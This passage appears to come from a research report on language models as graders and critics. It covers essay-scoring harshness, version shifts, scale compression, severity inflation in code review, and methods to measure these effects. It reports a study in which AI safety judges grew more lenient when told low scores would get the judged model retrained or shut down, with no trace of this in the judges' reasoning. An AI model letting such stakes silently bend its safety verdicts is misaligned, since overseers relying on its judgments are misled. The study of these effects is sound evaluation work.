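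Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used this model to audit 12 language models as essay graders, and fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. The audit covered 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection from a 2012 competition. Each grader scored every essay in a collection three times and returned only numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 has no ASAP results because its provider withdrew it partway through the audit.

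The table gives each judge's average difference from the human scores. The ASAP figures are percentages of the score range, averaged over four sets of essays.

| Judge | ENEM difference (points) | ENEM correlation with humans | ASAP difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | −19.1% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | −11.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | −21.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | .49 | −16.0% |
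| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | −21.7% |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | −16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | −17.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | −31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | −17.8% |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | −21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | −18.4% |

On ENEM, 11 of the 12 judges gave lower scores than the humans, and the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points. These differences were not visible in the correlations, which all fell between .47 and .56. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, although it scored essays 147 points too low on average.

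The ASAP results are stronger evidence than the ENEM results that these judges are harsh. Two trained people had scored each ASAP essay, and their averages differed by no more than 1% of the score range. All 11 judges scored below them on all four sets. The human ENEM scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who gave them. If those scores are too high, every judge will look harsher than it is, but the 219-point spread between the judges will not change.

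A judge's harshness also depends on the exam. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge on ENEM but scored 19% below the humans on ASAP, while Sonnet 4.6 went from harshest to the middle of the group. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the instructions, the order of the judges changed considerably in English but hardly at all in Portuguese. Asking for one overall ENEM score instead of five separate ones made some judges harsher and others more lenient. For some, the change was as large as the difference between the two exams.

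### New versions of the same judge

Sonnet 4.6 scored the ENEM essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between one year and the next would see its average fall by that much even if its students wrote equally well. Other updates raised scores, by 45 points from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 and by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. Scores fell by 19 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4. One company hosted all these models, so changes in how it ran them may account for part of the shifts.

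Harshness changes in different directions between versions, which is evidence against a steady trend toward harsher models. A finding about one version's harshness may therefore not hold for the next.

Sunkavalli had predicted that an update could change a judge's harshness without changing its agreement with humans. This was wrong for four of the five updates. The measure of agreement was weighted kappa, which, unlike correlation, falls when a judge scores everything too low. But a lower kappa doesn't show whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient. Rescoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions shows the direction. In a simulation, 20 essays were usually enough to detect every shift except the 19-point one, which needed about 100.

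### What human-scored essays can repair

A simple correction is to have people score a few essays, called anchors, measure the average gap between their scores and the judge's, and adjust the judge's later scores by that amount. Sunkavalli tested this on other ENEM essays. Averaged over the judges, the root-mean-square error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A correction that also rescaled the scores reduced the error to 154, though its advantage over the simple correction could be due to chance.

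Much of the error remains because harshness is only one part of it:

(typical error)² = (average gap)² + (spread of the errors around that gap)²

Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points and an average gap of 189, which leaves a spread of √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points. The same calculation for Llama 3.3 gives √(183² − 30²), or about 181. If calibration removed both gaps completely, Sonnet 4.6, the harshest judge, would be more accurate than Llama 3.3, the only lenient one. Rejecting Sonnet 4.6 for its harshness would therefore mean losing the better judge because of an easily corrected fault.

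The remaining error consists of disagreements about individual essays. Averaging several scores from the same judge for each essay makes its scores steadier but leaves most of these disagreements. Similarly, Cong and colleagues found that, after allowing for harshness in ratings of summaries, the cases where models' ratings were hardest to predict were mostly different from the cases where people's were, with a correlation of about 0.15.

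These disagreements matter most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, the humans passed and Nova Lite failed 56% of all the ENEM essays. Calibration on 100 anchors cut this to 10%. But the share that Nova Lite passed and the humans failed rose from 1% to 16%, so the calibrated judge still disagreed with the humans on 26% of the essays.

### Compression toward the middle of the scale

Adding a constant to every score works well only if the judge is equally harsh with good and bad work. Standard versions of the Rasch model usually make the same assumption, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes as possibly unrealistic.

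The assumption fails badly for the models tested in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. On average, their marks were between 0.8 and 4.2 points out of 100 below the universities' own, depending on the model and the university. But work that the universities had marked below 50 got 11.6 points more from the models, while first-class work (70 or above) got 11.9 points less. When the universities' marks for two assignments differed by ten points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3.

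Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact. A very high human mark probably reflects some good luck, so a second human would also tend to mark the assignment lower. Sunkavalli allowed for this on ASAP by sorting the essays by the first human's score and comparing the judges with the second human. Compression remained on two of the four sets, was absent on one, and reversed on the other. Corsi and colleagues had only one human mark per assignment and couldn't make this check, so their figures of 11.6 and 11.9 are probably too high. Still, the standard deviation of the models' marks was between 46% and 83% of that of the human marks, and luck in the human marks is unlikely to explain the bottom of that range.

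Compression is also harder to correct than a constant gap. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised the error to 7.6, because it magnified Claude's mistakes along with the real differences. Warning the models in the prompt against bunching their marks in the middle made none of them more accurate and lowered Claude's and GPT's marks, which were already too low. Combining the three models didn't solve the problem either. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with 19% expected if their errors were independent.

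Compression also appears in a medical test in which patients draw a clock face. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate), and low scores may indicate dementia. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 gave 57 of 97 unrecognisable clocks a 1 and 60 of 100 accurate clocks a 4. It could use the top score, since it gave a 5 to 22 of the accurate clocks and to 26 of the clocks that clinicians had scored 4. An image model trained on clinicians' scores made fewer errors toward the middle, although the human scores it was compared with had the same chance variation. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples first raised the share of accurate clocks that got a 5 from 22% to 52%, but raised the share of unrecognisable clocks that got a 0 only from 35% to 41%.

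A judge who compresses the rating scale looks harsh to people who do excellent work and generous to people who do poor work. The same tendency may partly explain why the models in the vulnerability study overrated low-severity flaws. Most users show a critic far more trivial problems than catastrophic ones, so compressed severity ratings would look inflated to them.

### The direction depends on the task

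Models give lower scores than people do in several other studies of written answers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared model judges with human raters on seven sets of texts rated on ordered scales, including chatbot replies and essays by learners of English. On six of the seven, every ordinary language model gave lower scores on average than the humans did. The gap was largest for the learners' essays. People put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, and no language model put more than about 4% there.

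One possible cause is that human raters follow conventions that the written criteria leave out. The grammar scale, for instance, describes its top level as native-like. People who rate learners' essays may award that level to a very good learner, while a model may take the words literally. Rao and Callison-Burch inferred such conventions from the judges' errors but did not test them. If they are right, the models don't know the raters' norms, which is the same complaint scientists made about AI peer reviews. One model trained specifically to choose among fixed answers matched the human ratings on these essays about as often as the raters matched one another, and nobody has explained why.

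*Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that ChatGPT was stricter than both human raters and Llama. The models also detected spelling and grammar mistakes that people seemed to overlook, so they could give lower scores without exaggerating any problem. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a certified human grader gave essay answers to a finance exam 5.6 points more on average than a model did, though the two agreed completely on about 70% of the answers. Because there was only one human grader, the gap could partly reflect that person's generosity.

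Language models aren't always harsh when they grade essays. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), some models gave higher scores than the human graders and others gave lower ones. Both Gemini models were harsher than the humans on ninth-grade essays but not on twelfth-grade ones.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer ten questions about each of 70 social-media comments, already rated by more than 200 people each. All nine models found the comments hateful more readily than the median human rater. The study calls this low severity, because it defines a severe rater as one who needs a lot of evidence to call something hateful. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily. This trend doesn't hold for every task, since Sonnet 4.6 graded essays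 more harshly than Sonnet 4.5.

The nine models exaggerated more on some questions than on others. They applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their other answers would predict, but they were generally less ready than predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. This looks more like a low threshold for complaining than like severity inflation, in which models would make the gravest accusations too readily.

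Other judges are far too generous. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025), 187 science teachers watched three classroom videos and commented on them. GPT-4, three trained people and an older machine-learning system then judged whether each comment showed the relevant knowledge. GPT-4 was the most lenient and the older system the strictest. GPT-4's odds of giving credit were about three times the human raters' for comments on students' ideas, and more than 400 times theirs for comments on how the teacher in the video responded, which are harder to judge. With a 400-fold difference in odds, a comment with a 10% chance of credit from a typical human would have about a 98% chance from GPT-4. The judges that approved most of the invalid comments on students' programs were similarly lenient.

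Vague criteria can make judges more lenient or harsher. GPT-4 became more generous when the task needed more interpretation, whereas MagicSchool's judge for "shallow" reasoning was far too strict. Both tests left the model to judge what counted as good enough.

### Harsh compared with whom

A judge can look harsh simply because the other judges are generous. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five models explain which kinds of business are risky for a payment network. Each model then scored all five explanations out of 10, including its own. GPT-5.1 scored its own explanation 0.33 points below the average score the other four models gave it, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored its own 0.31 below. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored their own more than 0.7 points above.

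Twenty-six experts from the payments industry scored the same explanations without knowing which model had written them, and the models' scores were 0.46 points higher than theirs on average. GPT-5.1's score for itself was within 0.01 points of the experts' average, and Claude's was 0.20 points above it, while Gemini's and Grok's were more than a full point above it. Without the experts' scores for comparison, GPT-5.1 and Claude would seem excessively self-critical.

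When researchers measure each judge against the average of the others, the differences for any one text always add up to zero. Unless the judges all agree, at least one will look harsh, even if all of them are too generous. The study used only five explanations, so it gives little evidence of how these models would score other work. It does show why calling a model harsh requires comparing its scores with human scores or some other independent standard.

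### Low scores and overstated criticism

In these studies, language models generally score essays too low but can be far too generous on other tasks. The direction of the error can also change with the model version or the quality of the work.

Even on essays, low scores do not show that models exaggerate faults. The judges in Sunkavalli's audit wrote no criticism, so their harshness may come entirely from how they convert faults into points. Nobody asked them to be tough, so sycophancy toward a user who wanted criticism can't explain their low scores.

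Suppose three reviewers of the noticeboard script all notice that an empty list stops it. The first calls this a minor problem and gives the script 6 out of 10. The second also calls it minor but gives 9. The third calls it critical and gives 9. The first reviewer is the harshest scorer but describes the problem accurately, while the third overstates its severity and still scores the script generously.

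The Rasch model could help measure this kind of inflation if several people and models rated the severity of the same findings. Then θ would be the severity of a finding and α would be a rater's reluctance to call findings serious, so a rater who inflates would have a low α. The human raters would also need to know what the work was for.

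## How to separate severity from emphasis

A critic that rates a missing docstring as minor and then describes it as an alarming failure gives readers two different impressions of the same problem. To judge how severe the problem is, someone has to look at its consequences without seeing the critic's wording. Other errors need different checks. The table lists six methods, ordered from those a team can build into everyday reviews to those that need an experiment.

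| Method | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Define severity by consequences | Inflated severity, and some false or trivial findings |
| Demand proof that can be run | False findings, and trivia that doesn't change results |
| Mix in clean controls and planted flaws | False findings, trivia and inflated severity |
| Rewrite findings in neutral words | Emphasis, and inflated severity that the wording hides |
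| Repair the flaw and review again | Trivia and inflated severity that fill a gap |
| Change only the audience | Whether the audience causes any of the four errors |

### Levels defined by consequences

A useful severity scale defines each level by what happens if nobody fixes the problem. For a program, it might look like this:

| Level | What happens if nobody fixes it |
|---|---|
| Critical | People come to harm, or they lose something valuable for good |
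| Major | The program fails at its main purpose, and users can't easily recover |
| Minor | The program fails in some situations, but users can easily recover |
| Trivial | The program still does everything it should |

Before choosing a severity level, the critic has to describe a concrete failure, including what triggers it, what happens next and who is harmed. On this scale, the division by zero is minor in the noticeboard script but critical in a program that controls a vaccine refrigerator, where it could spoil the vaccines.

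A critic should describe a problem before rating its severity. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge that has to give its score first tends to make up reasons to justify it. The same paper describes a judge that failed an AI agent for not mentioning a stray piece of punctuation. A human expert objected that the verdict gave a typo more weight than a three-year commercial commitment. The judge might have avoided this if it had been required to explain what harm the typo would do before giving a verdict.

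In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen suggest rules for rejecting code, though they did not test them. The model would have to cite the exact requirement the program breaks, give an input and output that show the failure, and separate possible risks from confirmed violations.

Definitions alone don't prevent inflated severity ratings. CVSS defines its ratings in detail, yet models still inflated many scores, partly by treating possible harm as demonstrated harm. A critic of the noticeboard script could claim that an empty list stops the display, that staff therefore miss a heat warning, and that someone collapses. Each step is possible, but the critic should have to give evidence for it or label it a guess. This requirement works badly for problems such as a confusing design, which may slow down every later change without causing a failure that the critic can point to.

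Some tools define their severity labels by what developers should do. In Anthropic's Code Review tool, "Important" means a bug worth fixing before the change goes in. Such labels are easy to act on, but they mix the harm a bug does with a team's release policy. The tool's findings don't block a change by themselves, which limits over-escalation. But according to Anthropic's training material, an engineer can use the tool's severity counts to block changes automatically. An inflated rating could then hold up a release.

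### Proof that can be run

A critic can describe a failure in convincing detail even if it never happens. When the work is a program, a reviewer can ask the critic for an input that triggers the failure and run the program on it.

Jin and Chen built a filter that uses the critic's own proposed fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, the filter runs both through the same tests. Some of the tests come with the collection of programming tasks, and GPT-4o writes the others from the task description. The filter's decision depends on the results:

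| Original program | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and gives the same outputs | Accept the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original, because the fix broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the collection's tests and let the model judge again, up to twice; if this settles nothing, keep the rejection |

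Suppose the critic of the noticeboard script supplies a fix for each complaint. One fix copies the caller's list so that the function doesn't modify it. The script returns the same averages with or without this fix, so the filter marks it as unnecessary. Another fix displays "no data" instead of dividing by zero. If the tests include an empty list and require that message, the original script fails and the fixed one passes, so the filter keeps the complaint.

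Adding a docstring changes no results, so the filter would discard that complaint as well. That is right for judging whether the program works, but it would also remove useful remarks about readability. The filter doesn't measure whether the division by zero is critical or minor, and it doesn't use the critic's description of the problem.

The table gives the results on HumanEval. Jin and Chen ran their longest prompt again for this test, so the first figures differ slightly from the earlier ones.

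| Model | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% → 23.2% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.0% → 8.7% | 1.9% → 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% → 5.8% | 7.8% → 6.4% |
| Mistral Small | 50.0% → 16.5% | 3.7% → 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% → 27.4% | 4.9% → 6.1% |

For Claude, the filter removed roughly 60 false alarms and added about two misses. Across the five models, the average false-alarm rate fell from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. QuixBugs's own tests are often shallow, and the share of its buggy programs missed rose by 2.5 percentage points after filtering for four of the five models.

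These results overstate the filter's usefulness because it could use the collections' own tests, which any program labelled correct should pass. Someone with those tests could run them and ignore the critic. In an ordinary review, good tests may not exist, in which case the filter would have to rely on tests GPT-4o writes. A correct program can fail such a test if GPT-4o has added a requirement, which may be why some false alarms got through the filter.

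Even a perfect demonstration shows only that a problem exists. Most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic's scanner reported to curl were real problems, but curl's maintainers considered them ordinary bugs.

A system can check each criticism of a scientific paper against the text, even though the paper can't be run like code. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) presents one such system, EquiReview-R. For each unresolved criticism, it looks for passages that support it and passages that count against it, then applies an explicit condition for treating it as resolved. For example, a passage describing a control group would resolve a complaint that the study lacks one. As with meta-verification, the model that does the checking can also be wrong.

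### Clean controls and planted flaws

Proof helps with individual findings. To measure how often its critic is wrong, a team can mix sound work and work with planted flaws into the critic's ordinary assignments without saying which is which. The reviews of sound work show how often the critic invents problems or fills a review with trivia. If experts agreed beforehand on how severe the planted flaws are, the team can also check whether the critic rates them too high or too low.

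Planting the same flaw in two programs is especially informative. A tester could put a division by zero in both the noticeboard script and the refrigerator program, and tell the critic what each program is for. If the critic rates both flaws as critical, it is ignoring their consequences.

A critic's findings can distinguish good work from bad even when its ratings don't, so the two need separate tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. When asked only to list defects in 12 clean and 12 flawed control proposals, Mistral Small 3.2 listed more for the flawed ones, which its predecessor had failed to do. But its scores separated the two groups less well than its predecessor's did. On a set of 300 proposals, it gave 93% the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for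 each.

Controls can mislead if they differ from ordinary work. In the same study, Gemma 4 scored the controls 0.30 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did. The gap was only 0.11 on 220 ordinary proposals, small enough to be due to chance.

Planted bugs are often much easier to find than real ones. Kumar and colleagues measured this with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of their five models, scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The median change was 5 lines long for planted bugs and 117 for real ones. A crude answer key probably widened the gap, because it marked the code developers changed in a bug fix as the bug's location, and such fixes also include unrelated tidying. Even so, a critic that does well on planted bugs may miss most real ones.

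A set of controls can also be smaller than it looks. If a critic misunderstands one program, it may misjudge every flaw in it, so ten flaws in one program provide less evidence than ten flaws in ten programs. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent flaws:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of flaws, m is the number in each program, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same program. With 100 flaws in ten programs and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 100 / 3.7, or about 27. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review with planted defects, the result disappeared after a correction for this kind of clustering.

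### Rewriting findings in neutral words

The most direct way to measure emphasis is to remove it and see whether experts change their ratings. This takes three steps:

1. An editor rewrites each finding. The new version keeps the location, the trigger, the claimed consequence and the evidence, but drops the critic's rating and any dramatic language.
2. A second person checks that the new version has kept every fact.
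3. Experts rate the findings on a scale of consequences. Chance decides which version each expert sees, and nobody sees both versions of the same finding or knows how the critic rated it.

The noticeboard critic's last complaint might become: "The function has no docstring, so a maintainer must read the code to learn what it does."

The difficult part is deciding what counts as wording. The phrase "will leave future maintainers helpless" is dramatic, but it also contains a claim about consequences. If an editor deletes such claims, the problem itself will seem smaller, and the experiment will overstate the effect of emphasis. It is safer to restate the claim in plain words and let the experts reject it if they disagree.

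Rewriting a finding can also affect its rating just by making it shorter or tidier. Format mattered when Zhang and Yang gave model judges extra facts about a proposal. Irrelevant facts changed one model's scores at least as much as relevant facts in the same format did. An experiment on emphasis therefore needs a third version of each finding that an editor has reworded and shortened but not softened.

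The studies of AI peer review described earlier did not separate the severity of a problem from the wording of the criticism. Kim and colleagues asked scientists to rate criticisms in the reviewers' original wording. The test in which Claude Opus 5.5 lowered a flaw's score after another model reorganised the report comes closer to separating them, but a model gave the ratings and the reorganisation changed more than the tone.

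Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports a related experiment on how a finding's presentation affects the way coding agents respond. The company gave agents either full review comments of over 6,000 characters or summaries of under 1,000. Claude Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines of code after reading full comments and 19 after reading summaries, while Claude Opus changed 11 and 9. In one task, Sonnet restructured eight files after reading the full comments, and the number of tests passed fell from 16 to 8 out of 17. With the summary, it fixed the same three problems in four lines and broke nothing. The full comments also contained more information, so this isn't a pure test of emphasis, but it does show that the same findings can lead to over-escalation in one form and not in another.

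### An invented audit

A hypothetical audit of 100 findings, all already confirmed as real, shows what neutral rewriting adds. The critic calls 60 of them major. Experts who read the critic's wording call 42 major, and those who read neutral wording call 30 major.

| Comparison | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Critic and experts reading its wording | 60 − 42 = 18 | How much higher the critic rates the problems than experts who have read the same words |
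| Experts reading its wording and experts reading neutral wording | 42 − 30 = 12 | How much the critic's wording raises the experts' ratings |
| Critic and experts reading neutral wording | 60 − 30 = 30 | How much the critic inflates severity overall |

An audit without the neutral version would count 18 inflated findings instead of 30, because the critic's wording would influence the experts too. The difference of 12 reflects the wording's effect on readers, not the number of problems the critic overrated because of emphasis.

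Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these totals. The experts reading neutral wording might rate as major only 26 of the 60 findings that the critic called major, along with 4 of the 40 that it called minor. The critic would then have overrated 34 findings and underrated 4, which gives the same difference of 30.

Part of the gap of 12 could also be chance. If 15 findings drop from major to minor with neutral wording and 3 rise, the 95% margin of error is about 8 findings either way. If 30 drop and 18 rise, the gap is still 12, but the margin is about 13, so the wording may have had no effect. Kim and colleagues found that experts disagree about significance often enough for this to matter. Having several experts rate each version would reduce the margin.

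The gap of 18 also needs careful interpretation, because the critic and the experts may have different ideas about what the work is for, or different standards for "major". Giving both the same scale and the same statement of purpose removes some of these differences, which is why the scale comes first.

### Repairing the flaw and reviewing again

A critic might report a major problem in every piece of work, however good it is. A single review can't reveal this if the work does have a major problem. To test for it, a researcher can repair the problem, confirm that the repair worked, and ask for another review in a session with no record of the first.

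If the critic reports a new major problem after the old one is fixed, the tester should check how the critic rated the new problem in the first review. The critic might rate a missing docstring as minor in the first review and major in the second, after the division by zero is fixed. The docstring is no more important than before, so the critic must be rating problems relative to the worst one left.

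The first review shouldn't limit the number of findings, because a serious problem left out by the limit could legitimately appear in the second. Reviews also vary from one run to the next, so the tester should also request a second review of the unrepaired work for comparison.

Repairs can also introduce real problems. Imbue had an AI reviewer examine 15 code changes that already passed all their tests. The reviewer flagged eight, six of them for missing tests. After an agent addressed the comments, one of the changes no longer passed. In another part of the work, the reviewer asked for more tests of a correct fix to a program's handling of colours. The agent added the tests but also rewrote the rounding and broke something that had worked. A second review would have been right to report a major problem in that code. Imbue did not run second reviews, so its experiment doesn't show whether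 the complaints would have continued.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises research papers in response to an AI reviewer. Revision resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was done or presented, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. The reviewer maintained its objections about novelty through the last round, often citing earlier work. This isn't evidence of exaggeration, because rewriting a paper can't make its idea more novel. These figures cover only resolved complaints, and a test for padding would also need to count the new complaints of equal severity that replaced them.

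### Changing only the audience

The methods so far can show that a critic exaggerates, but not whether it does so for an audience. To test this directly, researchers can keep the work under review the same and change only what they tell the critic about its readers or the consequences of its review. In the simplest version, they give the critic a fixed list of problems and ask only for severity ratings, so a request for a ruthless review can't affect the result just by producing more findings.

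Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested three open models that judged whether AI replies were safe. Each judge assessed the same 1,520 replies under four sets of instructions. One set mentioned no consequences, one warned that low scores would lead to the assessed model being retrained, one warned that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, and one promised that high scores would lead to its release to millions of people.

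The judges mostly became more lenient. In the most extreme case, a version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful replies under the neutral instructions and 23.3% when it read about the release. Most effects were far smaller. When the detailed results for the two safety collections are averaged, the drop is between 0.3 and 2.6 percentage points, depending on the judge and the message. Gupta and colleagues report somewhat larger averages, between 2.2 and 3.5 points.

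A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so a critic's reasoning may not show that its audience has influenced the critic.

The judges may have been responding to the extra text itself rather than to the consequences it described. Gupta and colleagues had expected the message about release to make the judges stricter, but it mostly had the same effect as the other two. Every message began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", while the neutral instructions had no extra paragraph. An unrelated paragraph of the same length would have tested this explanation, as Zhang and Yang's irrelevant facts did in their study.

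The experiment also concerned verdicts of safe or unsafe, and it did not include a user who wanted criticism. The earlier experiment with notes about users is more relevant, because Claude models claimed more flaws in sound arguments when the notes described someone who wanted rigour. But neither experiment compared severity ratings of the same problems for different audiences, so neither shows whether critics inflate severity because a user wants criticism.

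### Correcting for the critic's error rates

Once a team has measured a critic's errors on controls, it can estimate how much of its ordinary work is defective without checking every item. Lee and colleagues recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed rate is the share of items that the critic flags. Sensitivity is another name for the hit rate, and specificity is the share of sound items that the critic passes. If the critic flags 40% of items, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75, then

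true rate = (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%.

Working forwards gives the same answer. If 231 of 1,000 items are defective, the critic flags 90% of those (about 208) and 25% of the 769 sound items (about 192), which makes 400 flags in all.

The formula assumes that the critic makes errors at the same rates on ordinary work as on the controls. It allows the share of defective items to differ between the two, a case in which Lee and colleagues show that several other corrections fail. But if the error rates differ, the result can change substantially. If the specificity on ordinary work is 0.65 instead of 0.75, the true rate is only 9%. If the critic catches 90% of planted flaws but only 60% of real ones, the true rate is 43%.

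Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Write p for the observed rate, t for the estimated true rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. With n ordinary items, m₀ sound controls and m₁ defective ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 1,000 ordinary items and 100 controls of each kind, the estimate of 23% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Running the critic on a million ordinary items would reduce the margin only to about 10 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which is estimated from 100 sound controls.

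Experts who can label 200 controls could instead label 200 randomly chosen ordinary items, which in this example would give a margin of about 6 points without the critic. Lee and colleagues calculated that a critic equally accurate on sound and defective work must be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using, even under the most favourable conditions. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot replies was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier set. The correction is more attractive when a team can reuse one set of controls for many batches of work.

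The same formula can estimate how many findings are truly major. In the invented audit, the critic rated 26 of the 30 major problems as major and 36 of the other 70 as minor, so its sensitivity is 0.87 and its specificity is 0.51. With error rates this high, each percentage point of change in the share of findings the critic calls major moves the estimate by about 2.6 points. The estimate also doesn't show which findings the critic overrated.

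### What restraint can hide

Telling a critic that exaggerates to report only serious problems doesn't correct the exaggeration, because the critic uses the same faulty severity ratings to decide what to report. In the invented audit, this instruction would remove the 40 findings that the critic called minor, including the 4 that experts considered major, and keep all 34 that the critic had overrated.

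Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns developers that a model told "be conservative" or "don't nitpick" may examine the code just as thoroughly and find the same bugs, but leave out those it considers too minor. The model then seems worse at finding bugs. Anthropic recommends asking it to report everything, with a severity and a confidence level for each finding, and filtering the list in a separate step. If a single step has to both find and filter, the prompt should include a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result.

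A test by CodeRabbit seems to support this advice, though its results have another possible explanation. Flores and Vijay (2026) compared Opus 4.8 with the company's usual mix of models on 100 code changes. Critical findings fell from 35 to 29, and major ones from 119 to 81. Flores and Vijay suspect that Opus followed cautious instructions too literally. But minor findings and nitpicks roughly doubled, whereas an instruction to report only serious problems should have reduced them. Opus may instead have given lower ratings to similar problems. The published counts don't show whether the ratings were right, so the fall in critical findings could mean more missed bugs or fewer inflated ratings.

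Models given the same instructions also differ in how many problems they report. In Kumar and colleagues' main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported fewer findings than Claude Haiku 4.5 and missed 17 more bugs. On a separate benchmark of 50 real code changes with 136 problems identified by people, Sonnet found 30 and Haiku found 56. Sonnet's findings were correct only slightly more often, 35.3% of the time against 32.6%. A team using Sonnet would have read 55 wrong findings instead of 116, but missed 26 more real problems.

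When filtering is a separate step, the team can detect such losses by keeping the findings it hides from developers and having an expert check a random sample. Filtering can't recover problems that the critic never reported. EquiReview-R tries to find these by searching the paper again after checking the existing criticisms. One search ignores the current review, and the other looks for aspects of the paper that the review hasn't covered.
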